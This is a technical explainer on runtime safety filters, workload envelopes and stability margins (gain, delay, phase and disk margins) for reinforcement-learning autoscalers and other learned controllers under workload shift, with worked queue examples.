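# Runtime Safety Filters and Stability Margins for Learned Controllers Under Workload Shift

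## Feedback loops, learned policies and changing workloads

In a feedback loop, a controller measures a system, acts on it, and measures the result before acting again. Control engineers call the controlled system the plant. Such loops are common in computing. An autoscaler sets the number of servers behind a website, a congestion controller sets the rate at which a machine sends data, and a video player picks the bitrate of the next few seconds of video. Engineers have mostly written the rules for these controllers by hand. For more than a decade, researchers have also tried to obtain them by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. The result is called a learned controller, or policy. A policy that works well on demand resembling its training data may work badly on other demand, so anyone who runs one needs some bound on the damage. Stability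 margins and runtime safety filters are two ways to get such a bound.

### A queue and its autoscaler

Take a website whose requests wait in a queue until a server handles them. The plant is the queue together with the servers that empty it. Once in every control interval, say every 15 seconds, an autoscaler reads the backlog and sets the number of servers. The backlog then follows a simple rule:

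next backlog = max(0, backlog + arrivals − removals)

The maximum keeps the queue length from falling below zero. Removals are the number of servers times the requests each server clears in an interval. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive per interval and each server clears 10, so 100 servers keep pace with arrivals. The operator wants a backlog near 500, and the autoscaler adds one server for every 20 requests above that target and removes one for every 20 below it.

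Arrivals come from outside the loop and are part of the workload, which also includes how bursty the demand is and how much work each request requires. Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, formally defined this arrangement as one in which the next state depends on the current state, the controller's action and an outside input that the action does not influence. This assumption is good for a website until impatient users start reloading the page.

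### Learned policies and their place in production

Reinforcement learning treats the problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, a reward r(t) at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + … For the autoscaler, the state might be the backlog and the recent arrivals, the action might be the number of servers, and the reward might be the negative of the sum of the backlog and a penalty for each server. *VERA* (2026), a paper on memory scaling, argues that scaling suits reinforcement learning because each decision influences the states from which later decisions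 start.

As of 2026, such policies are still mostly confined to research. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes reinforcement learning for this kind of work as "not used in production at scale", and its re-tests of three published systems leave open whether learning beats the controllers that operators run. Production controllers are still mostly reactive and hand-tuned, though some use prediction. Google's Autopilot, for example, scales using moving-window statistics and a recommender trained by supervised learning. *Auto-scaling Approaches for Microservice Applications* (Xu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) finds much research on learned scalers, along with recurring complaints about long training, large data requirements and instability early in training.

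Most learned autoscalers would have to displace the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler of Kubernetes, the standard software for running applications on clusters of machines. The autoscaler multiplies the current number of replicas (copies of the application) by the ratio of the measured metric to its target and rounds up, according to Kubernetes' documentation, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*. Ten replicas at 90% processor use with a target of 60% become fifteen. Datadog's *State of Containers and Serverless*, based on the monitoring company's own customers up to late 2025, reports that over 64% of organisations running Kubernetes use this autoscaler. Only a fifth of the deployments that use it scale on custom metrics such as queue depth. The rest scale on processor or memory use alone, and a saturated processor gives much the same reading whether 1,000 requests are waiting or 10,000.

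### When the loop is stable

Near the target backlog the update rule becomes linear. Write e(t) for the deviation of the backlog from 500, and let d be the telemetry lag: the delay, in control intervals, between a change in the plant and the controller's observation of it. The autoscaler adds e(t−d)/20 servers, and these clear 10 × e(t−d)/20 extra requests. Hence

e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−d), with k = 10/20 = 0.5

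The number k is the loop gain, which measures how strongly one trip around the loop corrects a deviation. It equals the requests cleared per server (a property of the plant) multiplied by the servers added per request of excess backlog (a property of the controller).

With no lag, a deviation of 100 shrinks to 50, then 25. With a lag of two intervals, the autoscaler keeps correcting an excess that has already gone. A backlog that has stood 100 above target for a while falls to 75 below it, climbs to 56 above and drops to 41 below. These swings die out if one ignores the rounding to whole servers. With a lag of three intervals, the same rule produces swings that keep growing, to 125 below target, 150 above and 178 below, and a full cycle takes about 14 intervals, or three and a half minutes. The swings stop growing only when the queue runs empty or the servers run out. The loop then typically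 settles into a limit cycle, an oscillation that it sustains by itself.

A loop of this form is stable, in the sense that every deviation dies out, exactly when

0 < k < 2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits the result to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and extends it to pairs of coupled equations. For stability, the gain must stay below 2 with no lag, 1 with a lag of one interval, 0.618 with two and 0.445 with three. Khilji and colleagues put the observation lag for scaling tasks at seconds to minutes. With 15-second intervals, a one-minute lag is four intervals, and the gain must stay below about 0.35.

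The same condition explains some features of the Kubernetes autoscaler. Let x be the logarithm of the ratio between the replicas running and the replicas needed, and let d be the telemetry lag in intervals. If processor use is demand divided by capacity, the bare scaling rule reduces to x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−d), a loop with a gain of exactly 1. With no lag, the rule removes the whole error in one step. With a lag of one interval the loop is on the edge of stability, and with a lag of two it is unstable. The real autoscaler also ignores deviations within 10% of the target, and when it scales down it uses the highest recommendation of the last five minutes. The Kubernetes documentation describes such settings as a way to counter "flapping", the constant rise and fall of the replica count. Khilji and colleagues found that, in simulation, a plain threshold scaler swung between its replica limits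 under a ten-second lag, while one with these settings did not.

For queues, stability also has a looser meaning. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) calls a policy stable if its long-run average cost, here the backlog, is finite. A policy can meet one definition without meeting the other. The loop with a lag of three intervals is unstable around its target, yet its backlog stays finite if there are enough spare servers to stop each upswing. Conversely, a policy might hold the backlog at 500 but be unable to bring it back down from 50,000.

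### Four changes that go by the name of shift

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) use "workload" for whatever varies over time in a system's operating conditions. When the workload changes, the same action in the same state may have different consequences. In their example, a service sends a duplicate of any request still unanswered after a timeout, and a timeout that helps under one workload causes congestion under another. They also found that a policy trained beforehand performed poorly on a workload far from its training set. Their definition of workload covers changes that affect the feedback loop in quite different ways.

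The simplest workload change is an increase in arrivals. An extra 100 requests per interval changes the linear equation to e(t+1) = e(t) − k e(t−d) + 100. The added term is a disturbance, which raises the backlog without changing how the loop responds, so a stable loop stays stable. With k = 0.5, the backlog settles at 100/0.5 = 200 requests above target, where the correction cancels the extra arrivals. This holds only while the policy can add servers. If the cluster is limited to 120 servers, it can clear 1,200 requests per interval, and with 1,300 arriving the backlog grows by 100 every interval whatever the policy does.

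Arrivals can also become burstier while their average stays the same, which acts as a random disturbance. With no lag and independent arrivals, the standard deviation of the backlog is that of the arrivals divided by √(k(2−k)), which makes it about 15% larger for k = 0.5. If arrivals follow a Poisson process (independent requests at a steady average rate) and 1,000 are due, their standard deviation is about 32 and the backlog's is about 37. If the arrivals' standard deviation is three times as large, the backlog's is about 110. Heavy tails are worse, because the variance can be infinite and the formula then doesn't apply. One example is the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, which Khilji and colleagues used for service times after calibrating it to a Google cluster.

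Bursts also disrupt training because they can make good decisions look bad. Mao and colleagues trained a policy to assign jobs with Pareto-distributed sizes to one of two servers. The best rule is to choose the shorter queue, but it was hard to learn with the standard method because a burst of large jobs could follow any choice. When they compared each choice with what was achievable under the sequence of arrivals that followed it, the variance of the training signal fell fiftyfold and the test reward rose by 33%.

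A change in the plant can make the loop unstable because it alters the loop gain or the lag. Suppose a software update cuts the work per request by a third, so that a server clears 15 requests per interval. The work per request is a property of the workload, but it enters the equations through the servers' speed. If nobody adjusts the baseline of 100 servers, the queue drains and a third of the machines are surplus. If the operator cuts the baseline to 67, supply and demand match again, but the rule of one server per 20 requests now has a gain of 15/20 = 0.75. This exceeds the ceiling of 0.618 for a lag of two intervals, so the loop is unstable. Slower telemetry can also make the loop unstable without changing the gain. At k = 0.5, an increase in lag from two intervals to three is enough.

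This division between disturbances and gain changes is clear for a hand-written linear rule but less clear for a neural network. The network's slope, the number of servers it adds per extra request in the queue, depends on everything it observes, including the arrival rate. A rise in arrivals may move the network from a region where it adds one server per 20 extra requests to one where it adds one per 10, which doubles the gain even though the plant has not changed.

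The policy itself can cause the remaining kind of shift, when a few poor decisions lengthen the queue beyond anything it met in training. Pavse and colleagues describe a network that has learned on queues of about 10 jobs and must then respond to queues of 10,000. The slope of its response, meaning how the number of servers changes as the queue grows, could be anything at that length. If the slope is zero, the loop corrects nothing, and if it is negative, the policy removes servers as the backlog grows. They tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *VERA* names as the preferred algorithm for autoscaling, on queues where it learned while operating and nobody reset the system. Plain PPO was unstable in every experiment, though every method failed in the hardest one, so the load itself may have caused the instability there. In a simple case with one server and two queues, about 40% of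 its actions served an empty queue. A policy that minimises backlog should also keep it finite, but plain PPO did not learn such a policy in these experiments.

More training does not always fix this. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025), in *On the instability of local learning algorithms*, studied Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state and updates only the entry for the state it has just left. On an unbounded queue there is always a longer backlog whose entries are still at their initial values, so a learner that has mastered a backlog of 50 must still experiment at 5,000. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the average movement of the queues, this experimenting can drive the backlog up, with a positive probability that it never returns to its earlier level, even when always using one of the available actions would keep the system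 stable. In one example, mixing two individually stable actions makes the system unstable. The theorem applies to learning during operation. A policy frozen before deployment does not experiment, but it can still reach states it has never seen. To avoid relying on the learned policy in unfamiliar states, *RL-QN* (2020) uses it only below a backlog threshold and switches to a simple baseline rule above it, since a stable queue rarely gets that long.

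### What margins, oscillation analysis and filters promise

A stability margin is how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. With a lag of two intervals, the autoscaler has a gain of 0.5 and a stability limit of 0.618, so the work per request could fall by about 19%, raising the gain by 24%, before deviations began to grow. One more interval of lag would make the loop unstable. To compute the margin, an engineer needs a model of the plant and a model of the policy, or at least the policy's slope near the operating point. The margin applies only to small deviations around that point and doesn't limit the backlog after a large burst.

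Oscillation analysis predicts whether the loop will settle into a limit cycle and, if so, the size and period of the swings. An operator can compare this prediction with logs of how many servers were added and removed, and how often. The slope of the policy's response is not enough for this analysis, because rounding, thresholds and server limits determine the size of a swing. The analysis requires the policy's response to swings of every relevant size, so it needs more information about the policy than the other methods do and is the hardest to apply to a neural network.

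A safety filter needs no model of the policy, but it does need a sound model of the plant and a true bound on arrivals. Suppose the backlog must never exceed 2,000 requests and now stands at 1,500, the operator has declared that at most 1,300 requests will arrive in an interval, and each server clears 10 requests per interval. The servers must then clear at least 800 requests, which takes 80 servers. If the policy proposes 90, the filter allows it, and if the policy proposes 60, the filter raises the number to 80. This works the same way whether the policy is a neural network or chooses actions at random. The guarantee no longer holds if 1,400 requests arrive or a server clears 8 instead of 10. If servers take several intervals to start, the filter must also look more than one interval ahead. The filter does not prevent oscillation, since a backlog that swings between 0 and 2,000 all day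 stays within the limit.

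## Setting the limits and the workload envelope

Before a safety filter can check an action, the operator has to declare a safe set and a workload envelope. The safe set is the set of states the system must stay within, and the workload envelope is an upper bound on the arrivals in each control interval. In the earlier example, the safe set was a backlog of at most 2,000 requests, and the envelope was at most 1,300 arrivals per interval.

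### From a service target to a safe set

Operators usually promise a maximum waiting time, which they must convert into a backlog cap. If the queue serves requests in order, a new request waits for everything ahead of it, so the cap is about capacity times permitted delay. *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) suggests this calibration for a safety filter for packet queues. A hundred servers clear 1,000 requests per 15-second interval, so a permitted delay of 30 seconds, or two intervals, gives the cap of 2,000 requests.

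An autoscaler complicates this because it changes the capacity. With 80 servers, the same 2,000 requests take 37.5 seconds to clear. A fixed cap should therefore be based on the smallest capacity the operator expects to have while the queue is long. The operator can instead set a cap per server, as in AWS's guide *Scaling policy based on Amazon SQS*. If each message takes 0.1 seconds and may wait 10 seconds, each server can have 100 messages waiting.

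InfoQ's *The Mathematics of Backlogs* calculates the cap by multiplying the delay limit by the arrival rate rather than the removal rate. It relies on Little's law, under which the average number waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. The two methods give the same cap only when arrivals and removals balance. In a surge with 1,300 arrivals and 1,000 removals per 15-second interval, a 30-second limit multiplied by the arrival rate gives a cap of 2,600, and the last of those requests would wait 39 seconds.

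A cap in requests also assumes that each request takes about the same amount of work. If the work per request rises by a quarter, each server clears 8 per interval instead of 10, and the cap for 100 servers should fall to 1,600. The AWS Compute Blog likewise advises a smaller backlog target when processing takes longer. Setting a cap is harder when short and long requests are mixed. In *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, Tsai (2026) sent a language-model server a mix of short requests that could finish by their deadlines and long ones that could not. A limit on the number of requests let the long ones in, and 39–51% of the short ones then missed their deadlines. A limit weighted by output length kept every admitted request on time, but only by refusing 38% of the protected requests. Where the work per request varies this much, the operator can state the cap and the envelope in server-seconds,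 provided someone can estimate a request's processing time before serving it.

A cap on the total backlog still allows a policy to starve one class of requests. A service floor prevents this by guaranteeing a protected class a minimum share of capacity. Suppose checkout requests get at least 30% of a capacity of 1,000 requests per interval, or 300. At that rate, a 30-second target sets their backlog cap at 600. The floors must add up to no more than total capacity, and an operator who loses capacity has to lower them. When Tsai cut a server's throughput by 62% and left the floor unchanged, only 3 of 120 protected requests finished on time. The policy must also be unable to change which requests count as protected. When Tsai swapped the priority labels of five requests in another test, all five missed deadlines they had previously met.

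The safe set also needs a lower threshold at which recovery must begin. With 1,000 requests arriving per interval, the cap alone would let a policy keep 1,700 waiting all day. Bilal and colleagues require that, above the threshold, removals exceed the workload envelope by a fixed margin. With an envelope of 1,300 requests per interval, a threshold of 1,200 and a margin of 100, the servers must clear 1,400 requests per interval whenever the backlog is 1,200 or more. The backlog then falls by at least 100 each interval and gets from 2,000 to 1,200 within eight intervals, or two minutes. Clearing 1,400 requests per interval takes 140 servers. If the cluster has only 120, no policy or filter can satisfy the rule, and the operator must buy servers or turn requests away.

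In InfoQ's example, 25 consumers with no spare capacity process exactly the 10,000 messages arriving per second, so they never clear a backlog of 3.6 million. Adding five consumers clears it in 30 minutes, or in 43 if old messages are slower to process and the backlog drains at 70% of the expected rate.

Some services can tolerate a brief excursion. Bychkov (2026), in *Lyapunov-based analysis of functional stability for edge computing systems*, distinguishes a strong requirement, that quality never fall below its minimum, from a weak one, that it return within a set time. Let V be a weighted sum of the squares of each service's shortfall from normal quality, and let c be the largest V at which every service is sure to meet its minimum. Suppose control shrinks V at a rate α while disturbances add at most ρ, so that dV/dt ≤ −αV + ρ. If ρ/α is below c, recovery from a worse value V₀ takes at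 most

(1/α) ln[(V₀ − ρ/α) / (c − ρ/α)]

With c = 1, ρ/α = 0.5, V₀ = 4 and α = 0.5 per minute, that time is 3.9 minutes. The weak requirement suits a target such as "95% of requests within 30 seconds" better than a hard cap does, but the operator has to know α and ρ.

### A contract as the envelope

The firmest envelope is a contract on arrivals, and its standard form is the token bucket. *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking* (Jiang, 2026) defines it as a limit under which arrivals over any span of time are at most the rate times the span, plus a burst allowance. A rate of 1,000 requests per interval and a burst allowance of 300 requests give the envelope of 1,300 for one interval and a limit of 2,300 for two, because the burst allowance counts only once.

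Contracts from several customers can be combined by adding their rates and adding their bursts. An upstream service that delays requests can push traffic over the contract's burst limit, because it may release the delayed requests all at once. Jiang's review of the classical results gives the new burst as the old burst plus the rate times the maximum delay. At a rate of 1,000 requests per interval, a gateway that can hold requests for one interval increases a burst of 300 to 1,300.

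A public website has no agreement with its visitors about how much traffic they send, but it can enforce a limit. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon ECS API* describes such a limit for one group of calls, with a bucket of 50 tokens that refills at 20 per second. An account can therefore make at most 50 + 20 × 15 = 350 of these calls in 15 seconds, and any further calls fail. AWS recommends load tests to find how many requests a service can handle.

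If demand suddenly rises to 1,800 requests per interval, a gate that enforces the website's contract admits 1,300 in the first interval and 1,000 in each one after that. Admitted traffic stays within the envelope, but the gate refuses 500 requests in the first interval and 800 in each later one, and many of the refused callers will try again. The operator should count demand in front of the gate, because the traffic behind it looks almost normal. If no gate enforces the contract, all 1,800 requests reach the queue. Every interval is then a breach, meaning that real arrivals exceed the envelope, until demand falls or somebody changes the contract.

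### An envelope from recent traffic

Without a contract, the operator can take a high quantile of recent arrivals and add a margin. Bilal and colleagues suggest the 99th or 99.9th percentile. A day has 5,760 intervals of 15 seconds, so about 58 of them exceed the 99th percentile and about 6 exceed the 99.9th. The margin has to cover these intervals and any higher arrival rates that come later. Tsai points out that a percentile of sampled service times does not guarantee a bound on later requests, and the same is true of arrivals.

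Production systems such as Google's Autopilot already set resources this way. Users choose a lookback window, and Autopilot takes either a percentile or the maximum of processor use within it, according to *The Computer System Trail* (2026). *OptScaler* (2023) reimplemented this method and found the 90th percentile unsafe on every test set, while the 95th did better at a notably higher cost. *Energy-Aware Scheduling for Serverless LLM Serving on Shared GPUs* (2026) compared margins from 0 to 15%. Having no margin lowered service-target attainment by about 2%, and margins above 5% used more energy for almost no gain. The margin was meant for minor fluctuations, so this result is a poor guide to the margin a workload shift requires.

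A quantile responds late when traffic jumps. With a one-day window, the 99th percentile moves only after the new level has filled 1% of the window, which takes about 58 intervals, or 14.5 minutes, and every interval until then is a breach. *Tiny Autoscalers for Tiny Workloads* (2022) describes a similar weakness in Kubernetes, where the component that recommends processor allocations from past use, with recent data weighted more heavily, hardly responds to short, sudden changes.

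A one-hour window reacts within three intervals, but the overload soon becomes part of its normal range. InfoQ describes an order-processing queue whose payment service failed for about eight minutes. Clients kept retrying, arrivals reached 2.5 times their usual rate, and the queue kept growing for another 40 minutes after the service came back. A similar overload on the website would raise an hourly envelope from about 1,300 to at least 2,500 in under a minute. The breaches would stop while the overload continued, and the filter would require more than 250 servers, which the cluster may not have. The high readings would also stay in the window for most of an hour, so a second surge could pass without a breach.

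Gradual growth can loosen the envelope without any breach. If arrivals rise by 1% an hour and the margin is 5%, the envelope stays above them even as demand doubles in about 70 hours. Stopping envelope updates when breaches become frequent helps with a surge but not with gradual growth, and after a permanent shift somebody has to restart the updates by hand.

### The hybrid

Bilal and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which configured limits bound the quantile from both sides:

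envelope = min(ceiling, max(floor, quantile + margin))

Capacity should determine the ceiling. A cluster of 140 servers clears 1,400 requests per interval, so with a recovery margin of 100 it can support an envelope of at most 1,300. If traffic jumps to 1,200, the hybrid produces a few breaches and then adapts. If retries push traffic to 2,500, the envelope stops at 1,300 and every interval remains a breach, correctly, because the cluster can't carry that load. The floor prevents false breaches after quiet periods. The quantile may have dropped to 400 overnight, but with a floor of 900 the ordinary morning rise isn't a breach. Gradual growth still goes unnoticed until it reaches the ceiling, but the hybrid is the best default for a service without enforceable contracts because a surge can never raise the envelope above what the cluster can handle.

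### The backlog now, from a reading that is out of date

The filter needs the present backlog, but telemetry lag means that it has only an old one. Take a smaller service with an envelope of 500 requests per interval. The latest reading is 700 requests and is two intervals old. The logs show that 480 requests left the queue in each interval since. Nobody yet knows how many arrived, but unless there was a breach it was at most 500 each time. The backlog was therefore at most 700 + 500 − 480 = 720 after one interval and 720 + 500 − 480 = 740 after two. In general,

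present backlog ≤ old reading + envelopes since then − removals since then

Bilal and colleagues add a small tolerance for noisy counters. The filter then uses 740 wherever it would have used the true backlog.

The bound loosens as the lag grows. If 420 requests arrived in each interval, the true backlog is 580 and the bound is 160 too high. With a lag of eight intervals, it would be 640 too high, and the filter would add servers for requests that never arrived. A token-bucket contract reduces this error. If the limit of 500 per interval consists of a rate of 450 and a burst of 50, at most 950 requests can have arrived in two intervals, and the bound falls from 740 to 690.

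The calculation requires the actual number of removals. Suppose the controller has a record only of the capacity it ordered, which was enough for 1,500 removals in the first interval and none in the second. The formula gives 700 + 1,000 − 1,500 = 200. But at most 1,200 requests were available to remove in the first interval, so the queue emptied and the spare capacity went unused. Up to 500 requests could then arrive in the second interval. If the controller uses ordered removals, it must calculate the backlog one interval at a time and replace any negative value with zero, which gives the correct bound of 500.

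### Servers that deliver less than they should

Ordered removals have a second problem, which is that servers may fall short of the order even when plenty of work is waiting. Bilal and colleagues handle this with a service-tracking factor κ, between 0 and 1, such that

actual service ≥ κ × ordered service

Network calculus, the theory of worst-case delays in networks, has a closely related concept called the strict service curve. *Quality and Cost of Deterministic Network Calculus* (2016) defines it as a guaranteed minimum output during any period with a backlog.

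If κ is 0.8, a filter that needs 800 removals must order 1,000, which takes 100 servers instead of 80. The backlog bound also depends on κ. If the 480 removals per interval were the number ordered and κ were 0.9, only 432 would count, and the bound would rise from 740 to 836.

To estimate κ, Bilal and colleagues divide actual by ordered service in each interval of a calibration period, take a low quantile such as the 1st percentile, and subtract a margin. They use only intervals with a backlog, since an idle server looks slow. They also freeze the estimate when the platform is unstable or breaches are common, so that a brief overload can't change it. They never let κ fall below a configured minimum, so if the servers deliver less than that minimum, the filter will overestimate the service it gets.

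Calibrating κ in quiet periods gives too high a value if load slows the servers. In Tsai's experiments, the time to serve a request rose from 386 to 460 milliseconds when other traffic flooded the machine, so each processing slot ran at about 84% of its earlier rate. The calibration period should therefore include heavy load. Bilal and colleagues tested their filter only in simulation, so operators have no published value from a real scheduler to use.

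### The breach flag

The breach flag records whether the envelope held. For each interval, it is 1 if

arrivals > envelope + measurement tolerance

and 0 otherwise. A flag of 1 withdraws the guarantee for that interval, though the limit may still hold. In the earlier example with 1,500 requests waiting, 1,400 arrivals take the backlog to 2,100 if the filter has ordered the minimum of 80 servers, but only to the cap of 2,000 if the policy chose 90.

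The calculation uses only an arrival count and a declared number, so it needs no model of the policy. The policy also cannot affect the flag as long as arrivals come from outside the loop. Retries weaken this independence, because a policy that lets the queue grow causes retries that add to the arrival count and produce some of the breaches.

The share of intervals with a breach measures how far the workload has moved beyond what the operator declared. To measure the shift from the training data, the operator can set a second envelope at the 99th percentile of the training traces and log breaches of it, without passing this envelope to the filter. For Poisson arrivals averaging 1,000 per interval, that percentile is about 1,074. If the average rises by 10%, nearly four in five intervals exceed it, up from about one in a hundred. Arrivals would almost never exceed the filter's own envelope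 of 1,300, so its guarantee would still hold, but the breaches of the second envelope would show that the policy was working outside its training range.

An upper limit on arrivals can't detect a fall in traffic, which may be just as unfamiliar to the policy as a rise. Detecting a fall requires a statistical test on the whole distribution of arrivals. A change in the work per request doesn't change the arrival count, but it lowers the ratio of actual to ordered service, so the operator should log that ratio next to the flag.

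## Measuring how much gain and delay change the loop tolerates

Halving the work per request doubles an autoscaler's loop gain, and slower metrics lengthen its telemetry lag. Neither change raises the breach flag, which depends only on arrivals, so the operator has to measure separately how much gain and lag the loop can tolerate.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

If each server clears 10 requests per interval, an autoscaler that adds one server for every 25 excess requests has a loop gain of k = 10/25 = 0.4. With a telemetry lag d of one interval, the stability limit 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)) equals 1, so the gain can rise by a factor of up to 2.5. This factor is the gain margin. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) also defines a lower gain margin, for loops that become unstable when the gain falls. A lower margin is unnecessary here because a weaker rule corrects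 the queue more slowly but keeps it stable.

The delay margin is the extra lag that the loop tolerates. With a lag of three intervals, the gain limit is 0.445, still above the autoscaler's gain of 0.4, but with four it falls to 0.347. The autoscaler's current lag is one interval, so its delay margin is two intervals.

The phase margin requires following a wave around the loop. Suppose the backlog swings regularly, and let ω be the angle by which the swing advances in each interval, so that a swing lasting 12 intervals has ω = 30°. After one trip around the loop, the wave returns with its size multiplied by

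k / (2 sin(ω/2))

and with a delay of 90° + (d + ½)ω. The correction opposes the deviation, but a correction that arrives half a cycle late, at 180°, reinforces it. If the wave also returns at full size, the swing neither grows nor dies out, and the loop is exactly at its stability limit.

At a lag of one interval, the wave returns 180° late when ω = 60°. It returns at 0.4 of its original size, so the gain margin is 1/0.4 = 2.5, as before. The wave returns at full size when ω = 23°, where it is 125° late, which leaves a phase margin of 55°. Each extra interval of lag delays the wave by another 23°, so the exact delay margin is 2.4 intervals, or 36 seconds.

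Seiler and colleagues give typical requirements as a factor of two in gain (6 decibels) and 45° of phase. The autoscaler meets both.

### Two harmless changes that are harmful together

Doubling the gain leaves this loop stable, and so does lengthening the lag to two intervals. The two changes together make it unstable.

| Change | Gain k | Lag d | Stability limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
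| None | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Stable |
| Half the work per request | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Stable |
| One more interval of lag | 0.4 | 2 | 0.618 | Stable |
| Both | 0.8 | 2 | 0.618 | Unstable |

In the last case, the swings double every cycle, which lasts about nine intervals, so a deviation of 20 requests grows to about 300 in under ten minutes.

The separate margins don't capture this because each assumes that everything else stays the same. Doubling the gain raises the frequency at which swings return at full size from ω = 23° to 47° per interval. The phase margin falls from 55° to 19°, and each extra interval of lag now subtracts 47° instead of 23°, so the delay margin drops from 2.4 intervals to 0.4. One release could easily raise the gain and add delay, for instance by reducing the work per request and adding a processing stage to the metrics.

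Seiler and colleagues give a more extreme example, a loop that tolerates a phase shift of 45° or a gain change by any factor between 0.2 and 2.1, but can become unstable when both change slightly at once. They explain that engineers who designed controllers graphically rarely produced such loops because their controllers had few adjustable parameters. Automatic optimisation over a rich class of controllers can improve the separate gain and phase margins while making the loop less tolerant of simultaneous changes in both. Reinforcement learning is this kind of optimisation, and even a controller that is optimal for its reward may have almost no margin.

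### The disk margin

The disk margin represents both changes by one complex number f, which multiplies the loop. The size of f is the change in gain, its angle is the change in phase, and f = 1 means no change. Seiler and colleagues let f take any value of the form

f = (1 + δ(1 − σ)/2) / (1 − δ(1 + σ)/2), with |δ| < α

Here δ is a complex number, and the skew σ can allow more room for gain increases than for decreases, or the reverse. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every such f. Write L(ω) for the complex number that describes how a wave changes in one trip around the loop, and S = 1/(1 + L) for the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the closed loop passes on disturbances. Then

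disk margin = 1 / (largest value of |S(ω) + (σ − 1)/2| over all ω)

The loop tolerates any pure gain change between

(2 − α(1 − σ)) / (2 + α(1 + σ)) and (2 + α(1 − σ)) / (2 − α(1 + σ))

With no skew, σ = 0, this range runs from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to (2 + α)/(2 − α).

For the autoscaler with k = 0.4 and a lag of one interval, the disk margin without skew is 0.74. This guarantees stability for gain changes between factors of 0.46 and 2.17, or for phase changes of up to 41°. The upper gain limit and the phase limit are lower than the separate margins of 2.5 and 55° because the disk also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. If the gain doubles, the disk guarantees stability for only 18° of phase change, far less than the 47° that an extra interval of lag would then add. The first section's autoscaler, with a gain of 0.5 and a lag of two intervals, has a disk margin of only 0.18, which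 guarantees stability for gain increases of up to 20%.

The disk test also rejects some harmless changes. The autoscaler is weakest against swings that last about eight intervals, and one extra interval of lag shifts those by 44°. That exceeds the 41° the disk allows, yet the table shows the loop is stable with this lag. When the disk test rejects a change, the engineer should test that exact change with the stability formula or in simulation.

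Calculating the margin separately for each frequency shows which swings are most dangerous. Seiler and colleagues compare a simple model with measurements from many hard disk drives. The model matches the drives at low frequencies but differs from them in gain and phase at higher ones, so a controller that acts at those frequencies needs larger margins. The queue equation is likewise more accurate for swings lasting many minutes than for swings lasting two or three intervals, when server start-up times and rounding matter.

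### Measuring the margins of a neural policy

All of these formulas need the policy's slope, which for a neural network varies with the input. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) computes the slopes by automatic differentiation, which is also used to compute gradients in training. It then increases the delay in the resulting linear equations until the loop is about to become unstable.

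For an autoscaler, the engineer can hold arrivals at 600, 1,000 and 1,300 per interval in turn, let the loop settle, and calculate the slopes at each operating point. The smallest margin across these points is the one to report. A loop that is stable at every point can still be unstable while the workload moves between them.

A network that sees several past readings has a slope for each one, and the engineer has to include each slope in L(ω) because their sum alone can give the wrong margins. Suppose a policy adds 0.06 servers per excess request in the latest reading and subtracts 0.02 per excess request in the one before. For a steady deviation, it adds 0.04 servers per excess request, and the gain is again 0.4. But the policy also reacts to changes in the backlog, which reduces the gain margin from 2.5 to 2.07 and raises the delay margin from 2.4 to 2.6 intervals.

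The second step is to test the nonlinear loop in simulation. In *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019) find the gain margin by multiplying the policy's action by a factor, and the delay margin by feeding the policy old observations. They start each run near the equilibrium because the stability of a nonlinear loop is a local property. They used this method to search for policies with both high reward and large margins for a Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The resulting controllers outperformed ones trained for reward alone, both on hardware and when moved from simulation to hardware. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) measured the same margins numerically for a learned autopilot. *State-Compensation-Linearization-Based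 Stability Margin Analysis for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) formally defines gain and time-delay margins for some nonlinear systems and gives a way to measure them experimentally.

For an autoscaler, the factor should multiply only the policy's deviations from the settled number of servers, because doubling the total from 100 to 200 would move the loop to a different operating point. The combined example shows that the tests should cover a grid of gains and lags, since varying each one separately would have missed the unstable combination.

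A finite run doesn't always show whether a deviation is slowly shrinking or slowly growing. With a lag of one interval and a gain of 0.95, just inside the limit of 1, a deviation takes about 90 intervals, or 22 minutes, to shrink tenfold. Runs near the limit therefore have to be long. Rounding to whole servers may also leave a small self-sustained oscillation, so a run should pass if the loop returns to a narrow band around the target.

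### From activation functions to a matrix inequality

Simulation covers only the starting points and changes tested. A certificate is a proof that covers a whole set of them, usually starting from bounds on the policy's nonlinear parts.

Take the queue without telemetry lag. When the backlog deviates by e, let w be the number of extra requests that the policy's correction clears. Suppose the engineer knows only that w lies between 0.2e and 0.8e, and that the curve between these two lines may bend in any way. This is a sector bound, and it is equivalent to

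(w − 0.2e)(0.8e − w) ≥ 0

because the two factors have the same sign when w lies between the lines. The next deviation is e − w. Multiplying out the brackets confirms that

(e − w)² − 0.64e² + (8/3)(w − 0.2e)(0.8e − w) = −(5/3)(w − 0.2e)²

The right side is never positive, and the last term on the left is never negative. Therefore (e − w)² is at most 0.64e², so every deviation shrinks by at least 20% per interval. The proof adds a known inequality, weighted by 8/3, to the quantity it has to bound.

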